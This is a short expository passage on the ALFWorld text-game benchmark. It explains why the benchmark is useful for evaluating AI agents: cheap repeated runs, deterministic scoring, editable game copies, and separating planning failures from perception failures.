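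ALFWorld takes few resources to run, so researchers can also repeat each game many times and get more reliable scores. The arena's planning scores rest on one attempt per task, whereas *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* ran 64 attempts at every ALFWorld game and found that a model that often won some games almost never won others. The game decides each result by fixed rules, so two teams that run the same agent under the same settings should get the same score, apart from randomness in the agent's replies.

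Researchers can also copy and alter the game. Yang and colleagues tried every possible command in copies of a running game, which took only about three seconds per decision. Chen and Chen added a mug to one sentence to see whether the agent would reach for it. Experiments like these are much harder in a physics simulator, and harder still in a real kitchen.

The text form also separates planning from perception. An agent that fails a text task can't have misread a picture or dropped a cup, so the failure has fewer possible causes. The matching visual form makes this more useful because results on the two can be compared. RoboAgent's model failed almost four times as many unseen tasks from images as from text, so most of its visual failures came from seeing and acting in the simulator rather than from not knowing how to do the chore.
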